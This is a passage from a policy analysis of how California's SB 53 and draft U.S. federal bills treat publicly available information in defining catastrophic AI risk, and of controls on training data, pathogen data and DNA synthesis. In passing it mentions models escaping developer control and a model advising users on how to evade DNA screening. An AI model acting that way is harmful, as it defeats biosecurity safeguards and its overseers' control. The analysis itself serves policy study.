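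- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The public-information exclusion removes any risk that arises from information in a model's answers if people can already find that information "in a substantially similar form" in a public source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set.

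The law covers developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These thresholds apply regardless of the exclusion, so a large company whose model only repeated encyclopedias would still have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The exclusion affects which dangers the company must treat as catastrophic in those documents, which harms it must report to the state, and which employee warnings the law protects.

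Unlike H.R. 8094, a House bill about training data, the wording applies to a model's output regardless of its training text, so it does not rely on premise 1. The wording matters mainly for the weapons clause, because a model that breaks into a bank's computers by itself does more than supply information, even if it learned every technique from a public manual.

### A late amendment

Legislators added the exclusion late. SB 53 dates from January 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved an early version by 10 votes to 0. When the bill returned to the committee that September, it included the exclusion. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's analysis of the 5 September version, lists the exclusion among changes made to "address opposition concerns". Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold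 from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and the bill became law on 29 September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces letters from a supporter and opponents of the bill, and neither letter discusses the exclusion. Three business groups objected to the focus on large companies, the reporting schedule, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. Anthropic supported the bill because it relied on disclosure and avoided prescriptive technical rules. A court would find little in these documents to explain the exclusion's purpose. The staff's paraphrase of the exclusion also differs from the law, referring to "substantially the same form" and leaving out the words about foundation models.

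Before SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener had included a version of the idea in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, then included it in a June 2026 draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). About seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House has passed neither. The table compares the four wordings.

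| Text | What it does with public information | Can another AI model be the public source? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Excludes harm from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources | Yes, unless it is one of the very large models the bill covers, or derived from one |
| SB 53 (2025) | Excludes risk from information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" | No, if it is a foundation model |
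| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Covers weapons help only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available" | The draft does not specify |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Combines the June phrase with SB 53's exclusion | No under the exclusion, unspecified under the June phrase |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as "closely related" state laws that the bill is meant to displace, and New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched the state laws', but the draft has no separate exclusion for public information. Because related texts can differ on this exclusion, a developer cannot rely on California's wording in New York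 or Illinois without checking those states' laws.

### Accessible to whom

SB 1047 excluded information only if an "ordinary person" could get it and the access was reasonable. SB 53 has neither condition. Suppose a fact appears only in a $40 journal article, or in a thesis held by only one university library. Both sources are arguably "publicly accessible", since anyone could obtain them with enough effort, but an ordinary person would probably never learn that the thesis existed. SB 53's exclusion therefore seems broader than SB 1047's in this respect.

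Neither wording clearly requires that a person be able to understand the material, let alone act on it. A paper that only a virologist can follow is probably public under SB 53, though for the purpose of judging uplift it is hardly public to a beginner. A court could read "accessible" as "understandable", as in "an accessible book", but next to "source" it more naturally means "obtainable".

The FRONTIER Act uses "publicly available" in one place and "publicly accessible" in another, and defines neither. Courts often presume that different words in a statute have different meanings. Here, the wording may differ only because the sponsors combined the June draft with California's law. Export rules avoid some of this ambiguity by defining published technology.

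### How similar

SB 53 excludes information only if it is already public in a "substantially similar form". When a model copies a web page word for word, the form is the same. Translations and plain-language explanations are harder to classify. When a chatbot turns a specialist paper into instructions that a teenager can follow, the information stays the same but its form changes, and the new form may be the only reason the user can use it. There is a good argument that SB 53 does not exclude such an explanation.

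Copyright cases on "substantial similarity" would be a poor guide here, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the facts free for anyone to use. A model's answer could share every fact with a public source and none of its sentences. If a court borrowed the copyright test, a developer would lose the exclusion merely because its model had paraphrased a manual.

SB 1047 referred to "sources", while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act refer to "a source". Read literally, the singular means that one document must contain something close to the whole answer, so the exclusion would not cover answers that a model assembles from many documents. But both California and federal law normally let a singular noun include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise, so the singular alone does not establish the literal reading. The phrase "substantially similar form" gives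 that reading more support, because ten separate papers do not have the same form as one set of instructions.

### Whether other models count as sources

SB 53's exclusion mostly avoids the moving-baseline problem, because information does not count as public just because another chatbot has already given it. SB 1047 was weaker because it ruled out only the very large models it covered and their derivatives as public sources, so a smaller model trained independently could have counted as one.

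SB 53 still leaves two gaps. First, a biological AI model trained only on protein sequences may not be a foundation model, because its data are narrow and its output is not general. If it isn't, anything people can get from a free tool of that kind counts as public. Second, when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the forum becomes a source that is not a foundation model. A court could consider where the text originally came from, but that becomes difficult once other people have copied and edited it.

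A larger problem with the June draft is that its weapons clause covers only "assistance that is not publicly available" and doesn't exclude AI models' help from what counts as publicly available. A rival chatbot's help is publicly available if anyone can open a free account. Taken literally, the clause would never apply to a released model, because the model's own help becomes publicly available on the day of release. No sensible court would accept that result. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "not *otherwise* publicly available", which points to sources apart from the model itself, but the clause in the bill omits "otherwise".

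The sponsors fixed part of this by adding SB 53's exclusion, but they also created a conflict. If dangerous help is available only from a rival's free chatbot, the exclusion does not apply, because the only source is a foundation model. The help may still fall outside the weapons clause, though, because that clause requires assistance that is not publicly available at all. Congress could remove the conflict by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to both clauses.

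The FRONTIER Act also adds cyber weapons to the clause about assistance. Many criminals use known techniques, and in the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI supplied speed and labour more than secret knowledge. A developer could argue that such help is publicly available because the techniques are. If a person was directing the model closely, the clause about cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight might not apply either, so a billion-dollar attack could escape both clauses. The opposing argument is that hours of skilled work are themselves "assistance" that no public manual provides.

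### A failed yeast culture

A harmless example shows how much depends on these phrases. A home brewer grows yeast in a flask, and it stops multiplying after a day. She gives a model her notes and a photograph, and it draws on ten published papers. One reports that her strain cannot make a certain vitamin, another that long heating destroys the vitamin, and a third that her brand of growth medium contains little of it even before heating. The other seven help the model rule out contamination and other causes. It tells her that she heated the medium for too long and should add the vitamin afterwards. No paper discusses this combination of strain, medium and heating.

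None of the laws would apply to her, because nobody builds a weapon out of brewer's yeast. But the same kind of help with a dangerous organism could matter a great deal, so it is useful to ask whether the exclusions would treat the model's answer as already public. The result depends on what counts as "the information":

| Text | If each published fact counts separately | If the diagnosis counts as a whole |
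|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Excluded, if an ordinary person could reasonably get the papers | Probably not excluded |
| SB 53 | Excluded | Probably not excluded |
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside the weapons clause | Unclear, because people on a brewing forum or another chatbot might give similar help |
| FRONTIER Act | Excluded | Probably not excluded, but possibly outside the weapons clause |

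The second column gives the better reading of SB 53. The model draws a conclusion that doesn't appear in any form in the papers, and it judges this flask from the brewer's own notes, so no source contains that judgement either. The law also covers "expert-level assistance", and much of what an expert does is combine scattered findings to solve somebody's problem.

A company's lawyer could reasonably reply that every fact in the answer was public and that a careful reader could have drawn the conclusion from those facts. On this view, the model saved the brewer a few days of research, and the legislature did not mean to treat a good literature review as a catastrophe. The definition doesn't explain how to divide an answer into pieces of information, so the text alone is not enough to reject this argument.

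Small changes in what is public would change what SB 53 excludes. If somebody published a review article that combined the ten findings, the law would probably exclude the model's general conclusion, but not its diagnosis of the flask. Yet the review would make little difference to a brewer who did not know it existed. If she posted the model's answer online, SB 53 might also exclude an identical answer given to the next brewer.

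Developers will usually be the first to decide such questions, because SB 53 has them assess their own models. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. When the law's wording supports two readings, a company that adopts the more convenient one can often qualify for that exemption.

### Whether the exclusion is justified

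SB 53 already requires that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. A chatbot that only repeated a page the criminal could have copied from an encyclopedia would normally fail that test, even without a separate exclusion for public information. The simplest defence of the exclusion, that such a chatbot made no difference, therefore doesn't show that the exclusion is needed. The exclusion changes the result mainly when a model did contribute to the harm with public information, for example by selecting it, explaining it or helping with troubleshooting.

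Defenders of the exclusion can answer that a clear rule is useful even when it overlaps with a vaguer one. A company can show that information is on a public web page much more easily than it can prove that its model would not change anyone's chance of success. Testing this in laboratory trials takes months and costs millions, and the best trial so far was inconclusive. Without the exclusion, a cautious company might refuse to answer ordinary chemistry questions.

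The exclusion can also be defended as fair, because publishers and search engines can offer the same page without writing a risk framework, and it seems arbitrary to treat the page as catastrophic when a chatbot quotes it. This is a good reason to exclude quotation. It is a much weaker reason to exclude tutoring, because publishers and search engines don't read a user's notes, notice his mistake and tell him what to do next, as a chatbot can.

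The free speech argument for excluding public information depends on how the government uses the definition of catastrophic risk. American courts are wary of punishing people for repeating lawful public information, and whether a model's output is protected speech remains unsettled. SB 53 mainly makes companies disclose how they manage risks, which restricts the flow of information very little. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Because the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, the Secretary could not base an order on information that is already public. That protection is reasonable if the government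 can shut a model down.

The main objection to a broad reading of the exclusion is that, if each published fact counts separately, the law ignores any help a model gives by combining those facts and correcting the user's mistakes. Most of the science behind known weapons is in print, so the clause on expert-level assistance would cover little beyond help with new weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, by contrast, covers help with known weapons.

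A broad reading also lets companies benefit from hindsight. Once a company has its model's answer, its staff know which terms to look up and can find each part of the answer somewhere. Google's biologists did something like this with the Gemini conversations in 2026. Such a search does not show that the user could have found those parts without the answer.

Legislators could keep the exclusion's benefits and avoid most of its problems by adding that information is not public merely because its parts appear in separate sources. Obama's classification order already treats some compilations similarly. A company could still let its model quote an encyclopedia, but it would have to assess what the model adds when it selects, combines and applies public facts. The trials suggest that most of a model's help comes from doing this.

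### The federal bills in late 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the beginning of December 2026. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Trahan and four other members from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that day and was still there in early September.

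The sponsors have since come to disagree about the bill's content and timing. In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Obernolte wanted to act sooner. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Republicans hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The bill it describes would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports the same funding in the June draft.

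Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act could decide how much its public-information exclusion matters. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers over frontier-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That might prevent a state from regulating aggregated public information as a risk. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would not override stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then probably adopt a narrower exclusion than the federal one, or none. By late November she had not released the full text, so the wording of the exclusion could still change.

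Other House members have their own plans. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a second proposal on the same day as Trahan's summary. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, before the session ends. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing and audits.

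Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan AI legislation next year but is unsure of the scope and timing of any law, because the two parties will split control of Congress and the White House.

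Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises a 16 October Politico report on the draft's terms. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

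The reported terms of Anthropic's draft do not include an exclusion for public information, though a summary could easily omit one. Amodei followed the draft on 30 November with an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests, and government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such a waiting period would apply because of what the model can do, so a developer could not avoid it by showing that every fact in the model's answers was already public.

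## Rules aimed at the training data itself

Few legislators have tried to regulate public text itself, though they could if the text were the danger. Some rules require developers to disclose what their models were trained on, and one detailed proposal would limit who can get certain biological data. Neither approach would keep ordinary public text from people or models.

### Disclosing what a model learned from

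The European Union's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, a developer names the large public datasets it used, describes licensed and user data in general terms, and lists the web domains that supplied the most material. A large company must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped.

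According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. A novelist could use it to check whether a developer had copied a website that hosts her books. Developers also use the template to describe how they removed illegal content, such as terrorist material, but this doesn't cover an ordinary virology paper, which is legal. The Act deals with weapons in its separate rules on systemic risk, which apply regardless of where a model's knowledge came from.

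The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a similar duty. Democrat Don Beyer introduced it in March 2026 with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a year to write the regulations. Companies would have to summarise where their training data came from and how they collected it, describe its size and composition, and explain their "data governance procedures". The rules would cover a company if its model performed well at tasks that pose a significant risk, had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

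The bill has no statement of purpose and does not mention copyright. Its main aim seems to be public accountability, since it would have the FTC consult civil rights and consumer advocates and would require information about the demographic make-up of the data. Biological and chemical weapons appear only in a clause about test results, which would require companies to report a model's precautions for dangerous questions. The sponsors therefore treated misuse as a problem of model behavior and asked about training data for other reasons.

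Disclosure of this kind would reveal little about a model's dangerous abilities. A summary of the training data for almost any frontier model would list web pages, books, code and scientific papers. A list of domains might include a scientific publisher, but its site holds thousands of harmless papers for each hazardous one. Even a complete list of documents would not show how well the model could combine the information in them or correct a beginner's mistakes.

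A better use for disclosure would be to check companies' claims about filtering, which outsiders cannot do now. The FTC could interpret "data governance procedures" to include what share of the corpus a filter removed and how the developer tested the result. It should not ask for a public list of the removed documents, because attackers could use the list to find dangerous material. The Department of Energy withheld the Nth Country physicists' bibliography, which posed the same problem. H.R. 8094 would let companies redact material to protect public safety if they identified and briefly justified each redaction.

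The U.S. House of Representatives bill exempts any "fully open-source model". A draft of the bill does not define the term, so a company might argue that releasing the weights was enough. The European law excuses open-source developers from some paperwork but still requires a summary of the training data. An exemption makes some sense if the aim is accountability, since a developer that publishes its data has already disclosed more than a summary would. It is harder to justify as a way to prevent misuse, because nobody can recall an open model.

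The draft defines a foundation model much as SB 53 does, so a biological AI model trained only on genetic sequences might not qualify. But the case for controlling training data is strongest for such models.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name resembles the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated. A virus's genome alone might belong in BDL-1, while measurements linking changes in that genome to how well the virus spreads could belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4.

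| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection | Checks on users' identity, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
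| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

Bloomfield and colleagues put the "vast majority" of biological data in BDL-0 but do not estimate a percentage. All the restricted types concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins would stay open. The researchers describe their examples as preliminary.

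Scientists would use data in the top two levels through a trusted research environment. A scientist sends a program to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. English health researchers already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. An environment for pathogen data could also stop users from removing the weights of a model trained there. No one has shown that these systems can handle large AI training runs. Some of the other proposed tools also need more work. For example, editing may remove the watermarks that would trace a leaked dataset to its source.

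The levels rest on the assumption that a model's abilities closely follow the kind of data it learned from. There is some evidence for this. The filtered protein and genome models did worse on viruses. Some of the same researchers also trained the genome model Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect people, which its developers had left out of its original training data, and it got better at predicting other such sequences.

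The assumption could still fail at the higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of viruses' behaviour to matter more than genetic sequences alone, because cells and organisms are too complicated to predict that behaviour reliably from a virus's genome. But they acknowledge that several models predict how well viruses thrive using only sequences. If models can learn enough from widely available sequences, restricting the measurements will achieve less, and they say they would have to revise the levels.

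### Why the proposal covers only new data

The controls would apply only to data that scientists have yet to create. The reason is practical, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* explains, because nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. The proposal's designers therefore accept premise 1 of the argument about public text where it is already true, and try only to prevent it from becoming true of the most dangerous future data.

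General text is also a poor target for such controls because the same idea usually appears in many places, whereas a new set of laboratory measurements exists in one place until its owners release it. Producing such measurements takes money and skill, while computing power and model code have become easier to get. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite free expression as a reason for governments to be wary of restricting data.

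Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the researchers, told Axios that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The levels address the danger that a specialised model might help a skilled person design something new, so they do little about the help novices received from chatbots in the trials.

Axios explained the proposal with a version of premise 2, writing that AI systems can create only "based on what's in their training data". The proposal needs only a weaker claim, that a model performs substantially worse without the data and that people would struggle to get the data elsewhere.

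More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios reported that they had endorsed this framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that the researchers endorsed data controls.

### Objections to restricting pathogen data

Restrictions would slow some useful research. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. They want guaranteed deadlines, a route of appeal and public money for secure computing, so that small laboratories can comply. These measures would reduce the burden on research, though committees would need enough staff to meet the deadlines.

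A new outbreak would be the hardest test of the levels, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how they would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, but somebody has to recognise the outbreak first. Scientists published a genome of the new coronavirus on about 11 January 2020, almost three weeks before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. A bare genome would probably have been in BDL-1, so even if the exemption had come slowly, researchers might have faced only registration and logging. Vaccine and drug researchers soon needed measurements in the higher levels, where delays would matter more. Data released during an outbreak also stays public after the outbreak ends.

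Deciding which level applies could also be difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier research rules as vague for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board turn the definitions into objective rules that specify virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Until somebody writes those rules, nobody can say how much research the levels would affect.

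The most serious objection is that other countries might not take part. One foreign laboratory could publish measurements that American laboratories had to protect, and every developer could then use them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if all nations with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules. Even so, a partial system could delay some AI abilities, which would help if defenders used the time.

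A trusted research environment would also give scientists who need withheld data a way to get it, which was missing in the bird-flu dispute. It might make open-weight models safer to release, because attackers would find it harder to get the data needed to restore what developers had filtered out.

Congress has shown more interest in making biological data easier for AI to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a Senate bill, S. 4069, that would direct NIST to set standards so that certain biological datasets are "ready for use" in AI models. The two aims are compatible, because Bloomfield and colleagues also want better-standardised data for legitimate researchers. But a programme that prepares data for AI without sorting it by risk could create the problem they want to prevent.

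### Computational work under the July 2026 research policy

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, such as by helping it spread more easily, and that could significantly harm society. Research that might have such a result can still receive funding if an independent body first reviews it and confirms that it falls outside the ban. Scientists who fail to report unexpected dangerous results may lose federal funding for up to five years.

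The policy's prohibitions do not cover purely computational research, such as developing biological software or using it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country the government distrusts. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a physical agent based on the computer's design, if the result would meet the policy's definitions.

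There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. As the Congressional Research Service explains, someone has to make and test a design to find out whether it works. The policy also avoids burdening thousands of scientists who use computers to design drugs. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) discusses the policy alongside the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, with biotechnology as a priority.

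But a digital design is easy to copy, and people who read it later may have no federal grant to lose. The policy does not stop scientists from publishing dangerous designs or a model that can produce more of them, although it tells research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. It also requires the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI and biology, which may lead to rules later but restricts nobody now.

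The policy could still reduce the supply of dangerous training data. Much BDL-4 data would come from experiments showing that a change makes a virus worse, and the government will no longer fund experiments that set out to do this. The reduction would be incomplete because the policy binds only federally funded scientists and institutions and merely encourages others to follow it. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want their data rules to apply to everyone. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance on applying the policy, and an existing funding suspension continues until their new review systems are ready.

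### What other controls could stop

Two reports from August 2026 treat data as one of several places to intervene. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA-synthesis screening separately. It attributes the growing threat to AI help with biological knowledge and design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and automated laboratories. Of these, only AI help with biological knowledge has much to do with public text, and someone could benefit from the other changes without using a chatbot.

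RAND's report recommends nine measures and focuses on pandemics at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, says in a RAND podcast (2026) that no single measure is "bulletproof". She divides the danger into three categories: AI could help people acquire biological weapons, get around controls on materials, or design something that does not exist in nature. Restrictions on new pathogen data mainly address the third category, but public text matters most in the first, where rules about data are least able to help.

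The table compares the possible controls on the assumption that the relevant text is already public.

| Control | What it could still stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing training data | Nothing directly | Any dangerous ability the summary does not reveal |
| Filtering a model's corpus | Recall by that model without outside help | Search tools, supplied documents and further training |
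| Limiting access to new pathogen data | Abilities that depend on unpublished measurements | Existing data and foreign releases |
| Testing models before release | Release of a model that makes public facts much more useful | Abilities that testers miss |
| Checking and monitoring users | Tutoring or agent work for a suspicious user of a hosted model | Open-weight models and careless companies |
| Screening DNA orders | Purchase of dangerous DNA, even from a published sequence | Unscreened suppliers, and attacks that need no synthetic DNA |

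Testing and user checks are better suited than data rules to the kind of uplift the trials measured, because they directly address the help a model gives with explanation and troubleshooting. A tester can measure whether novices do better with a model without tracing every sentence to its source. A company can also stop helping someone even if all their questions are about published work. However, a user stopped by one company's checks may just switch to a more permissive model, as in one of Anthropic's 2026 cases.

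DNA screening depends least on keeping knowledge secret. When a customer orders custom DNA, the supplier compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who is buying. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of the smallpox virus, whose genetic sequence anyone can read. A supplier can still refuse to make that DNA. *AI Biorisk* preferred this kind of physical control to rules on models, and it works whether an attacker got the sequence from a paper, a chatbot or a specialised design tool.

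The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a policy group that helped organise the letter. The companies had little to lose by signing, because the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. Their support is therefore weak evidence that models need no rules of their own, though this is not an argument against screening. Anthropic also proposed legal duties for AI developers that month.

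On 5 November, the White House issued a new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Private companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that screen nothing. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to the whole market, and members of both parties have introduced screening bills in each chamber.

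Screening also has technical limits. The Congressional Research Service reports NIST's view that AI could design dangerous sequences that current tools fail to recognise. A trained scientist at a respectable institution may also pass the customer check, and such people made the requests that worried Anthropic. Screening does nothing about cyberattacks or most ordinary poisons, which were the subject of most of the ChatGPT requests reported in July 2026.

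Combining several controls can make up for some of these gaps. Suppose, hypothetically, that user checks stop half of would-be attackers and DNA screening stops 80% of the rest. Together they stop 90%, provided that getting past one does not make it easier to get past the other. Guerra's second category is a reason to doubt that condition, because a model that advises users on how to avoid screening, against the purpose of its own safeguards, would weaken both controls at once. Developers therefore need to test for that kind of help separately.

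Foreign suppliers are another gap. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%, and an attacker could order from any country with weak rules. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could still spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. Data controls lack this advantage because a foreign laboratory can post its measurements online for free and reach every AI developer in the world without selling anything in the US.
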